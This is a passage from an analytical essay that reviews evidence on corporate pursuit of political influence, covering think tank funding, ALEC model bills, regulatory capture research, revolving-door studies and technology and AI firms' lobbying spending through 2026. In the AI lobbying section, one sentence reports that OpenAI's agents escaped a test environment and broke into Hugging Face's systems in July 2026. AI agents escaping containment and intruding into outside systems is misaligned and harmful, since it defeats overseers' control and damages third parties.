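Companies also fund think tanks, which research policy and try to influence it. American think tanks that are charities don't have to publish their donors' names, though some do, often grouping donations into broad ranges. Freeman and Cleveland-Stout (2025) of the Quincy Institute, itself a foreign-policy think tank, reported that more than a third of 50 leading American foreign-policy think tanks disclosed nothing about their donors. Corporate foundations' tax returns show some of this funding, but they omit money that companies give directly.

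Donors tend to choose organizations that already agree with them, so even a complete list of donors wouldn't show that the money changed what a think tank wrote. A free-market institute may have opposed carbon taxes long before an oil company funded it. Farrell (2016), in *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change*, analysed about 40,000 texts from 164 organizations that opposed action on climate change. Organizations with corporate funding were more likely to produce polarizing texts and emphasized different themes from the rest. This is a correlation, and companies may have picked the groups whose message they liked.

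*Hall of Mirrors* comes closer to showing influence, because it links a group's comments to recent grants and the grantees it studies include think tanks. But it covers only comments to agencies, which are a small part of what think tanks produce.

### How model bills reach state legislatures

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) drafts "model bills" that state legislators can introduce as their own. Its members include state legislators, businesses, conservative foundations and advocacy groups, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez told Good Authority. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of ALEC, describes how corporate representatives and legislators write the bills together in "task forces". ALEC then supplies the bills to legislators along with research and political advice. According to the student-run Harvard Political Review, ALEC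 doesn't publish a list of its paying members or minutes of its drafting sessions, and the bills carry no attribution when legislators introduce them.

Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, used leaked ALEC documents to find out who introduced ALEC's model bills. One of his datasets covers the states that enacted ALEC bills in 1995 and the legislators who sponsored them. He found that lawmakers were more likely to use the bills when they lacked the time and staff to write their own, especially if they were already sympathetic to business. Many state legislators work part-time with few aides, so a finished bill is very useful to them.

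When no leaked list of sponsors exists, researchers have to compare the text of model bills with that of state bills. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, digitized nearly 1,000 leaked proposals to do this. One simple method splits the model bill into every run of, for example, five consecutive words and counts how many also appear in a state bill. A 200-word model bill has 196 such runs. If 150 of them appear in the state bill, the score is 150/196, or 77 per cent. Researchers have to remove stock legal phrases first, because unrelated bills may share them.

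Because the score measures only wording, it can count bills that depart from a model on the main point and miss bills that follow it closely. If a legislator inserts a single "not" into the model, 192 of the 196 runs still match and the score is 98 per cent, although the bill may now require the opposite. If she replaces every fifth word with a synonym, the score falls to zero while the policy stays the same.

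The largest count comes from *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. The reporters compared nearly a million state bills with model legislation. They found more than 10,000 bills introduced over eight years that copied models almost entirely, and more than 2,100 of these, about a fifth, became law. To tell whether copying helped, we would need to know how often similar bills passed in the same legislatures when nobody supplied a model.

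Copied text shows where a law's wording came from, but not what would have happened without the model bill. A legislator who already wanted to cut business taxes might have written her own bill or copied one from another state. ALEC can also copy from a state. Florida passed its "stand your ground" law on self-defence in 2005, and ALEC then adopted a model based on it, so later laws that resemble the model also resemble Florida's. Hertel-Fernandez's finding about overstretched legislators makes ALEC's influence more plausible, because some of them might not have found time to write a bill. But it also suggests that ALEC mostly helps politicians do what they already favour.

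Garrett and Jansa (2015), in *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks*, asked whether state laws were closer to an interest group's model or to the laws of states that had acted earlier. They studied self-defence laws and restrictions on insurance coverage for abortion, and found that the models were at the centre of both policy diffusion networks. This makes it less likely that states were only copying each other, but it doesn't show that the laws would have failed without the models.

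The model bill in the abortion case came from Americans United for Life, a nonprofit that opposes abortion. *Copy, Paste, Legislate* also traced some copied bills to liberal groups. Since the 1890s, the Uniform Law Commission, whose members the states appoint, has drafted laws for states to adopt, mainly so that contracts and wills work the same way across state borders. Organizations with very different final goals have therefore adopted the same method, probably in part because a single draft can serve fifty legislatures. But a hospital or university that drafted model bills to protect its funding would be a better test of instrumental convergence than Americans United for Life, whose final goal is close to changing the law itself.

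## Regulators who move to industry, and the evidence for capture

Government agencies usually apply laws by writing detailed rules, inspecting firms and granting or refusing licences. An industry that captured its agency would gain lasting power over its own regulation, which is worth far more than one favourable bill or a friendly comment letter from a charity it funds. Capture would therefore be some of the best corporate evidence for instrumental convergence, if firms aimed at it. People often allege capture, but their evidence usually concerns who gained from a regulation, and much less often what the firms intended.

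### Stigler's theory of why industries want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The more common view was that governments regulate to protect the public. Stigler noted that the state can coerce people, which even the largest company can't legally do, and listed four ways for an industry to profit from this power. The industry can seek a subsidy, a limit on new competitors, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine), or price controls that stop its members from undercutting one another.

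Stigler thought that an industry would usually rather have the government limit its competitors than give it cash. In his example, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers \$5 billion a year or more, although \$2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer who built a refinery to collect it. He hypothesized that every industry or occupation with enough political power will seek to control entry. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

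This hypothesis is close to Goal Pursuit, since it predicts that many different groups will seek the same kind of influence. Most of the groups share the final goal of income, but universities, one of Stigler's examples, do not. He described them as skilled at obtaining public money, with over \$3 billion a year in federal funds, but unable to keep other institutions from claiming a share.

Stigler argued that democracies agree to such policies because it takes voters time and effort to become informed. A voter who pays a few dollars more for fuel has little reason to study oil quotas, while the industry stands to gain billions. An industry can also supply the votes and resources that political parties need. But it doesn't get everything its largest members want, because small firms have votes too. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of their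 daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent.

Stigler's main statistical test concerned the weight limits that American states imposed on trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed best with railways over short distances, so railways should have fought hardest for strict limits where their hauls were short. Across 48 states, Stigler found that limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where rail hauls were longer, by about 2,900 pounds for each extra 100 miles. These limits were also looser where farmers owned more trucks and where roads were better. The three factors accounted for about half the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks, they accounted for only a quarter, and road quality had no statistically significant effect.

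The pattern fits pressure from railways, but it also fits legislators who listened to farmers and wanted to protect weak roads. Stigler's most direct evidence of railway involvement comes from Texas and Louisiana, where weight limits differed in a way that road damage can't explain. Both states allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

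His second test asked whether states licensed an occupation earlier when it was larger or more concentrated in cities, either of which should make it politically stronger. Stigler admitted that these results were not robust. More than half of the estimates for the 11 occupations were statistically insignificant.

### What would count as proof

Stigler later advised researchers to deduce the intended effects of a policy from its actual effects. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss reject this advice. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a result or process in which regulation consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. They ask anyone who alleges capture to provide three things:

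- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for critics to show it to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that the public interest could be defined by the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. By that standard, an agency that weakened a clean-air rule in violation of the statute would be moving away from the public interest. But this approach can't detect capture of Congress itself, and legislatures passed most of the truck limits that Stigler studied.

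Many claims of capture rest only on who gained from a regulation. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to succeed. One of their examples is a standard that limited cotton dust in American factories. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and presumed that the firms now valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the standard may have survived because American institutions make any rule hard to change, or because the public supported it.

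Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closer to meeting the standard than any other American case, since critics in the 1970s alleged both harm to the public and industry influence. But they think it still falls short, because it has not been proven that the airlines' actions caused the policy.

Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent may lead researchers to miss real cases of capture, since firms have good reason to hide their intent. An agency may therefore be captured even if the evidence doesn't meet this standard. But intent is essential to a test of instrumental convergence, because a benefit that an industry receives by accident is not evidence for Goal Pursuit.

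Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off without the regulation or with a completely new one, and weak when the regulation still does some good. In the conclusion to the same book, they suspect that strong capture is far less common than weak. This is reassuring about harm, but it doesn't measure how much power firms seek, because by their own account an agency could act entirely in an industry's interest and still count as weakly captured if the public happened to benefit.

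Stigler was mainly concerned with industries that wanted more regulation. Carpenter and Moss think recent cases more often involve "corrosive" capture, in which an industry gets an agency to weaken its rules or stop enforcing them. Firms may agree on this more easily, because a barrier to entry helps some and hurts others, while lower costs can help them all.

### How large drug companies can gain without capture

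The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. Several studies have found that the FDA approves drugs from larger and more experienced companies faster. By Stigler's rule this would be evidence of capture. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) uses a mathematical model to test whether the same pattern could arise if no company had political influence over the agency.

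In the model, the agency cares about its reputation for protecting patients. It watches trials of a drug and has to decide when to stop and approve. Observed harm after time $t$ is

$$X(t) = \mu t + \sigma z(t),$$

where $\mu$ is the drug's true danger, $z(t)$ is random noise with variance $t$, and $\sigma$ measures how much the noise obscures the danger. Waiting gives the agency more information, but it also angers patients who want the drug.

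A simplified calculation shows why familiarity helps a company. Suppose that the agency approves a safe-looking drug once its uncertainty about $\mu$, measured as a variance, has fallen to $v^*$. If the variance is $v$ at the start, standard statistical updating gives a review time of

$$t = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{v^*} - \frac{1}{v}\right).$$

As an invented example, suppose $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $v^* = 0.1$, with time in months. The review takes nine months for an unknown company with $v = 1$, and five for a company with $v = 0.2$, which the agency knows better from its earlier drugs. In Carpenter's full model, companies that submit more applications can expect faster and likelier approval even when their safety record is worse than average.

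In Carpenter's model, the first company to treat a disease also has an advantage. Patients without any treatment press the agency hardest, so it decides faster on the first drug than on later ones, even if the later ones are better. Larger companies have more money to develop drugs and will often be first. They can also survive a delay that would ruin a start-up.

Carpenter found that faster approval for large companies fits both explanations, so it can't decide between them. He didn't rule out capture at the FDA, and he points out that political influence could add to these advantages. Costly rules in general raise a similar problem. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that large firms could bear the costs of drug-testing requirements and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 more easily than small ones. Many smaller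 banks closed or sold themselves after the reforms, but it doesn't follow that large banks had sought the rules for that purpose.

### What lobbyists lose when their senator leaves

If the pattern of winners can't establish capture, another approach is to examine how influence might work. The revolving door is the most studied route. According to Bombardini and Trebbi, about 37,000 people lobbied the US federal government between 1999 and 2008, and career records exist for about 14,000 of them. Former congressional aides made up 11 per cent of the sample, and former members of Congress about 1 per cent.

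Clients might pay former officials for their contacts or for their knowledge of policy and procedure. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separated the two by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. When the member leaves Congress, the contact loses its value, but the lobbyist's knowledge remains. Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost an average of 24 per cent of their revenue when the senator left, or roughly \$180,000 a year for a lobbyist with median revenue. The fall was sudden and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more powerful. For former aides to members of the House, the fall was about 10 per cent and only weakly significant.

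Clients were evidently paying partly for something specific to the senator, though three quarters of the revenue remained after the senator left. They may have been paying for favours, or for a former aide's knowledge of which arguments persuade the senator, which also loses its value when the senator leaves. The study measures what clients were willing to pay, not whether they got the policies they wanted.

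In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) found that when a politician moved to a new committee, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to move to the new subject too. They identified connections from the lobbyists' own campaign donations. A lobbyist might switch from health to defence because her contact did, whereas if only expertise mattered, a health specialist would keep lobbying on health. They also found some specialists to whom politicians of both parties listened, which suggests that expertise matters too, but connections earned lobbyists extra money more consistently than expertise did.

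These two studies are good evidence that firms buy access, which is a way of seeking influence. But both concern elected politicians. Regulators don't need campaign money, but many will later need a job, which firms can offer.

### Favours for a future employer, or a display of skill

A regulator who hopes to work in the industry could go easy on a firm so that it will hire her. Researchers sometimes call this the rent-seeking or quid pro quo hypothesis, and if it is right, the revolving door would weaken regulation. Under the human capital hypothesis, she could instead enforce the rules strictly to show how well she understands them, because firms want employees who can prepare them for a strict regulator. The revolving door would then strengthen regulation.

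Average leniency among regulators who later join industry is not enough to show whether they were trading favours or displaying skill. If they were trading favours, they should have been lenient towards firms that might hire them, particularly when those firms were recruiting. A display of skill should be visible in their work on all firms, and the better or stricter regulators should get the jobs.

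Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, applied this reasoning to American patent examiners, many of whom leave to join the law firms that file patent applications. The comparison works roughly as follows. Suppose that an examiner who later joins a firm approves 80 per cent of that firm's applications and 70 per cent of everyone else's. The firm may simply file better applications, so one also looks at her colleagues. If they approve 72 per cent of the firm's applications and 70 per cent of everyone else's, her extra leniency is

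$$(80 - 70) - (72 - 70) = 8$$

percentage points. (These figures are invented.) In the real data, examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. Other inventors also cited the resulting patents less often, a sign of lower quality.

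This is the clearest evidence for favours, because the leniency follows the job prospects so closely. But it doesn't show that the firms asked for anything. An examiner can work out for herself that a firm will remember who approved its applications, and the firm may hire her just because it knows her. She would then be doing the favour to advance her own career.

Evidence from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law, points against capture. DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured how aggressive each case was by the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Enforcement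 was generally more aggressive when the lawyers later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC. However, they found some evidence of favours among lawyers based in Washington.

The difference between patents and securities cases makes sense because patent firms want their applications approved, while firms that defend executives get more business when the SEC is aggressive and want lawyers who know how to win. The skill hypothesis should therefore hold best where employers profit from strict enforcement, which most regulated companies don't. The SEC results could also partly reflect how the agency assigns work, if it gives the most serious cases to its best lawyers and private firms then hire them.

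Many American banks answer to both a state and a federal supervisor, who take turns examining them on a schedule fixed in advance, so a bank can't choose the gentler examiner when it is in trouble. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two supervisors apply identical rules. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks in states with more lenient supervisors failed more often, so the leniency probably harmed the public.

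Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. The supervisors' leniency was related to how much weight they gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to their resources. A state supervisor may worry that a harsh rating will reduce lending to local businesses. By Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, the study describes a plausible shift away from the public interest but provides no evidence that the banks intended or caused it.

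In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used published career histories to track when supervisors moved between government and private jobs. More of them left for the private sector in periods of intense enforcement, the opposite of what one would expect if banks hired supervisors as a reward for leniency. Banks' demand for people who understand the rules seems to be highest when breaking them is most expensive. But the study compares periods and places, so it doesn't establish that the toughest supervisors got the jobs.

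Another test is whether regulators give up pay to keep their prospects in industry. For a year after leaving, US officials whose basic salary was above a certain threshold may not contact their former agency on behalf of a new employer. In the working paper *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found that many salaries were just below the threshold. They estimated that, in agencies with broad powers that often dealt with a few firms, about a third of regulators gave up some 5 per cent of their potential pay to stay below it. Those regulators also issued fewer and less costly rules.

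Regulators therefore appear to value industry jobs enough to change their behaviour. How they change it depends on what their likely employers want, so the number of regulators who move to industry is a poor measure of capture. These studies all measure the behaviour of regulators and provide much less evidence about why firms hired them.

### Kwak's idea of cultural capture

A regulator may favour an industry without wanting anything from it. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes how American financial agencies repeatedly adopted policies that banks wanted in the two decades before the crisis of 2007 to 2009. For example, in 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised national banks, proposed to exempt them from more state laws. It received over 2,700 comment letters. Excluding form letters, the great majority opposed the plan, but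 the agency kept its core. Kwak accepts that the regulators may sincerely have believed that free financial markets were good for the public, and he tries to explain why they found that belief so easy to hold.

His explanation is cultural capture, in which an industry's influence works through shared assumptions about the world. He describes three ways this can happen.

Regulators may trust people they identify with. In an experiment with Swiss officer trainees, whom the army had randomly assigned to platoons, participants trusted members of their own platoon more than others. Bank supervisors often work inside the banks they supervise. Kwak tells of a bank executive who introduced himself to someone he took for an official of the new consumer protection bureau. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," and turned out to work for the bank's regular supervisor.

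Regulators may also defer to people of higher status. In one experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly because of their scores in a trivia quiz, and other players offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Before the crisis, bankers had wealth, prestige and the support of famous economists.

Finally, people find it harder to act against those they meet regularly. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on how productive the colleagues behind her were, but only if they often worked the same shifts. In early 2011 the head of the agency that regulates derivatives said that more than 90 per cent of its 475 recent meetings had probably been with large institutions or corporations. The revolving door adds to these contacts. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial agencies registered as lobbyists, so even a supervisor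 who does not want to move to industry may have to deal with a former colleague who has.

These experiments show that identity, status and relationships can affect decisions, but the stakes were mostly small and the participants were not regulators deciding on a rule. Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture determined a policy. He wrote in a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), that the hard part was telling it apart from "plain old ideology". A supervisor who believes in free markets may make the same decision as one who has absorbed the outlook of the bankers she supervises.

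Researchers could still test parts of the idea by looking at differences between firms. An ideological supervisor should be equally lenient towards every bank, while one under cultural influence should be more lenient towards banks whose staff she knows or resembles. Fixed rotation would help, because banks don't choose their examiners. Researchers could compare the ratings a bank received from examiners who had studied or worked with its managers to the ratings it received from other examiners. To rule out favours for a future employer, they could look separately at examiners close to retirement. Following the senator study's method, they could also check whether an examiner's ratings change when her contact at the bank leaves.

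Such tests would miss a supervisor who had come to identify with banking as a whole. To detect that, agencies would need to vary how closely their staff work with the industry, for example by moving randomly chosen examiners out of the banks' offices and comparing their later decisions with those of examiners who stayed. If the examiners who moved became stricter, everyday contact had probably made them more lenient, although the change could also come from losing information that the banks gave them.

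### Whether the firms intended it

Kwak thinks that sophisticated interest groups try to shape how regulators see the world, and some surely do. But the mechanisms he describes can work without that intent. A bank that hires the best graduates, pays them well and sends them to meetings gains status and familiarity with its regulators, even if it is only trying to run a bank. Carpenter and Moss therefore apply their usual test, and count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately worked to bring it about for their own benefit.

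The looser kind of cultural capture is weak evidence that firms pursue control of their regulators. It fits Goal Realization better, since a sympathetic regulator is useful to a firm however the sympathy arose. The favours in the patent study and the leniency of state bank supervisors are also weak evidence of pursuit, because regulators' careers and local loyalties can explain them. Evidence that firms pursue control would have to come from the firms rather than the lobbying register, such as a record of hiring a regulator's staff just before a decision that affected them, or internal documents that explain why.

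In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised the railway president Charles Perkins not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' federal regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising in a way that was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would probably come to share the railways' point of view as it aged. He thought it wise "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Generations of scholars have cited the letter as proof of capture, though Carpenter and Moss object that it contains only a prediction and doesn't show that the prediction came true. The letter is much better evidence that companies pursue influence over regulators, because Olney recommended such influence as a means to his client's ends. But it is one lawyer's advice to one railway president, and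 few documents like it survive.

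## How technology companies came to lobby, 1998 to 2026

Unlike the railways that Olney advised, American software and internet companies grew up without a federal regulator, and several paid little attention to Washington until they were rich. They later became some of the biggest spenders on lobbying, so comparing their records from before and after the change gives a rough indication of what makes a company start to seek influence.

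### Microsoft and the antitrust case

Microsoft was twenty years old and had annual revenue of \$6 billion when it opened its first lobbying office in Washington in 1995, according to Fortune's *Microsoft's Capital Offense* (1998). The office's only employee was Jack Krumholtz, a 33-year-old lawyer with almost no government experience. Birnbaum (2002) describes him spending most of his day on the phone in his Jeep.

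Microsoft's lobbying budget rose by about a third in 1997, to just over \$2 million, The Irish Times reported, and nearly doubled to \$3.74 million in 1998, according to the BBC. In May 1998 the Justice Department sued the company for illegally protecting its monopoly in operating systems. The two had already been in dispute for several years, which may explain why the budget began to rise before the suit. Microsoft's donations to parties and candidates rose even faster, from about \$250,000 in the 1996 election cycle to almost six times as much in the next one, according to CBS News.

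Some of this effort went into weakening the agency that was suing the company. The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft Allies Urge Congress to Cut Antitrust Unit’s Budget* reported that Microsoft's representatives urged Congress to cut about \$9 million from President Clinton's proposed budget for the Justice Department's antitrust division. Nonprofits that received money from Microsoft also asked for limits on the division's spending, after an all-expenses-paid trip to visit the company. Carpenter and Moss ask for evidence of industry action and intent, and this is unusually direct evidence of both. It doesn't show that the campaign affected the case.

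Microsoft stayed in Washington after the American case ended. Seattle Weekly later found 19 people in its office there, still under Krumholtz, seeking support against European antitrust sanctions and pursuing government contracts. This is consistent with Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra's finding that firms rarely stop lobbying once they have paid the cost of starting. The lobbying staff may also have looked for new work once the original problem was gone.

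### What six companies spent

Later companies followed a similar path, though their timing varied widely. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog took 2012 totals for Microsoft, Google and Facebook from the filings, and a year later gave those for Amazon and Apple. The 2017 figures come from Reuters' *Google, Facebook spend big on U.S. lobbying amid policy battles*, and the 2023 figures come from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). For 2025, Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* covers most of the companies, while *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives Amazon's total and 9to5Mac gives Apple's.

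| Federal lobbying, millions of dollars | 1998 | 2012 | 2017 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3.7 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| Google (Alphabet) | new company | 16.5 | 18.0 | 12.0 | 13.1 or 16.6 |
| Amazon | – | 2.5 | – | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Facebook (Meta) | did not exist | 4.0 | 11.5 | 19.3 | 26.3 |
| Apple | – | 2.0 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Nvidia | – | – | – | about 0.6 | 5.0 |

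(A dash means that these sources give no figure, and the company may still have lobbied. Nvidia's 2023 figure is what remains of the \$6.19 million that Issue One counts since December 2022 after subtracting 2024 and 2025.)

Small differences in the table mean little because the sources count differently. Google's 2025 total is \$13.1 million in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* and \$16.6 million in Issue One's count, probably in part because Alphabet files through several subsidiaries, as Fortune (2026) notes. *Google spent \$18M lobbying D.C. in 2012. Apple spent \$2M* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2013) gives a higher figure for Google in 2012 than Consumer Watchdog does, and Infobae puts Nvidia's 2025 spending at about \$6 million. Prices have also roughly doubled since 1998, so Microsoft's lobbying budget has grown by only about a third in real terms.

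### Whether spending follows threats, size or rivals

Size alone is a poor explanation for how much technology companies spend on lobbying. In 2012 Apple had about three times Google's revenue and spent about an eighth as much on lobbying. Microsoft's revenue almost quadrupled between 2012 and 2025, while its lobbying budget rose by a quarter. If the budget had risen in proportion to revenue, as spending does across firms that lobby, it would have reached about \$31 million in 2025.

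Companies have also started lobbying sooner after their founding. Facebook hired its first federal lobbyists in 2009, after five years, and the AI developer Anthropic registered after two. Later companies may have learned from Microsoft's experience, or may have entered businesses that the government was already watching.

Threats help explain the timing of many increases in lobbying spending. Google's spending rose from \$5.2 million in 2010 to \$9.7 million in 2011, according to Consumer Watchdog, and to \$16.5 million in 2012. During that period, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Google for antitrust violations, and Congress was considering SOPA, a bill against online piracy that Google opposed. eWeek's *Google Overtakes Microsoft in Federal Lobbying Spend* reported that Google's spending passed Microsoft's around then. Because the two disputes overlapped, the totals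 don't show how much of the rise was due to each.

The evidence is weaker on whether lobbying spending falls when a threat passes. Facebook's spending nearly tripled in 2012 as it settled an FTC privacy case with no fine but 20 years of privacy audits. The next year its spending rose another 61 per cent. Facebook, since renamed Meta, spent \$8 million in the first quarter of 2025, shortly before an FTC antitrust case against it went to trial (Axios, 2025). A judge dismissed the case that November. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) shows that Meta's spending still rose from \$5.8 million in the third quarter to \$6.5 million in the fourth. However, Meta had other reasons to lobby, including bills on children's online safety, and the FTC later said it would appeal.

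Google is a counterexample to the threat explanation. It spent less on lobbying in 2023, when the Justice Department was suing it in two antitrust cases, than in 2017, when it faced neither. Lobbying may be less useful against a lawsuit than against a bill, because judges rather than politicians decide lawsuits.

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, is not in the table but shows the clearest rise and fall in lobbying spending. According to Axios, it spent \$2.8 million in 2022, \$8.7 million in 2023 and \$10.2 million in 2024, as Congress moved to force a sale of TikTok or ban it. In 2025 President Trump delayed enforcement of the resulting law and brokered a sale, and ByteDance's spending fell to \$8.3 million. Spending moved in the expected direction, but it was still about three times as high as before the threat.

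An opportunity can lead a company to lobby more, as a threat can. In August 2022 the US government began to require a licence for sales of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia returned to federal lobbying that December. It spent \$640,000 in 2024 and nearly eight times as much in 2025, when a new administration might relax the restrictions. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that this followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang's own meetings may add little to Nvidia's reported spending, because he probably stays below the Act's one-fifth limit on time spent lobbying.

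Nvidia's success may not last, because lawmakers from both parties are now trying to add tighter chip controls to the annual defense bill. Nvidia has sought Democratic lobbyists since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, so it is looking for influence with whoever holds power.

Microsoft probably also expanded its lobbying in Washington partly in response to rivals that were there first. A month before the 1998 lawsuit, Microsoft (1998) complained that its competitors had "hired guns in Washington, D.C." who were campaigning for government intervention. According to Deseret News, its critics, led by Sun Microsystems, Oracle, IBM, America Online and Novell, reported more than \$11 million in lobbying expenses in one year, compared with Microsoft's \$4.6 million. CBS News in turn credits Microsoft with leading a rush of software companies to open offices in Washington.

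Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more than \$1 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, their first time passing that amount in a quarter. Both companies and OpenAI then cut their spending in the fourth quarter. They may have been watching one another or following the same bills.

The history of one industry can't fully separate these explanations, because a company that grows large also attracts regulators and makes enemies among its competitors. The table also includes only companies that became large spenders on lobbying, so it doesn't show how many technology companies of similar size never did. It is most useful as evidence about timing. Companies whose founders had shown little interest in politics began to seek influence when a government decision could cost or earn them a great deal, as Goal Pursuit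 would predict. They were slow to stop, which fits Goal Pursuit less well, and because they all seek profit, they provide no evidence about breadth.

### AI developers with public missions

Two newer companies look more useful for testing whether organizations with different goals turn to lobbying. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission, according to its charter, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's business has since taken the same legal form. Both companies also have investors who expect a return, so a charity would be a better test than either.

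Anthropic registered to lobby for the first time in 2023 and spent at least \$50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios. OpenAI also began that year and spent \$260,000. OpenAI's spending rose to about \$1.7 million in 2024 and, by Issue One's count, \$2.99 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent \$2.22 million and Anthropic spent \$3.53 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Through the third quarter, the companies' own reports for 2026 total \$3.75 million for OpenAI and \$5.64 million for Anthropic, both still far below Meta's total.

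Each company's lobbying topics follow events in its business. In June 2026 the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, and federal rules for releasing new models became one of the industry's main lobbying topics. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then lobbied on cybersecurity evaluations and safety oversight, according to Infobae, and on antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Anthropic's lobbying topics included chip exports, children's online safety and a bill to make data-centre companies pay electricity costs that households now bear.

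Organizations with very different aims also lobbied on AI. In the third quarter of 2023, AARP listed age discrimination in hiring through AI among its lobbying subjects, and the Recording Industry Association of America listed the use of AI on creative works. Major sports leagues, Coca-Cola and Nike listed AI too. These filings are better evidence of broad interest in lobbying on AI than technology companies' spending alone, though AARP and the recording industry already had lobbyists, so adding a subject took little extra effort.

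The developers' positions on regulation are mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 813, a California bill on independent assessment of AI systems, and in September 2026 OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules. Other companies fought state laws. For example, Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Meta funded state-level campaigns for candidates who preferred innovation to "stringent regulations", in the words of one of its committees.

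### The super PACs and Alex Bores

The largest sums went into elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, opposes most AI regulation and wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) lists the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale among its donors, who had given over \$100 million. Meta started one super PAC for California and another, with a promise of tens of millions of dollars, for state candidates across the country.

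Two former members of Congress, one from each party, set up a rival network called Public First that favours stronger safeguards. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it \$1 million. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. This condition may matter less than it seems, because if the gift paid for the nonprofit's policy work, the group could ask other donors to concentrate on elections.

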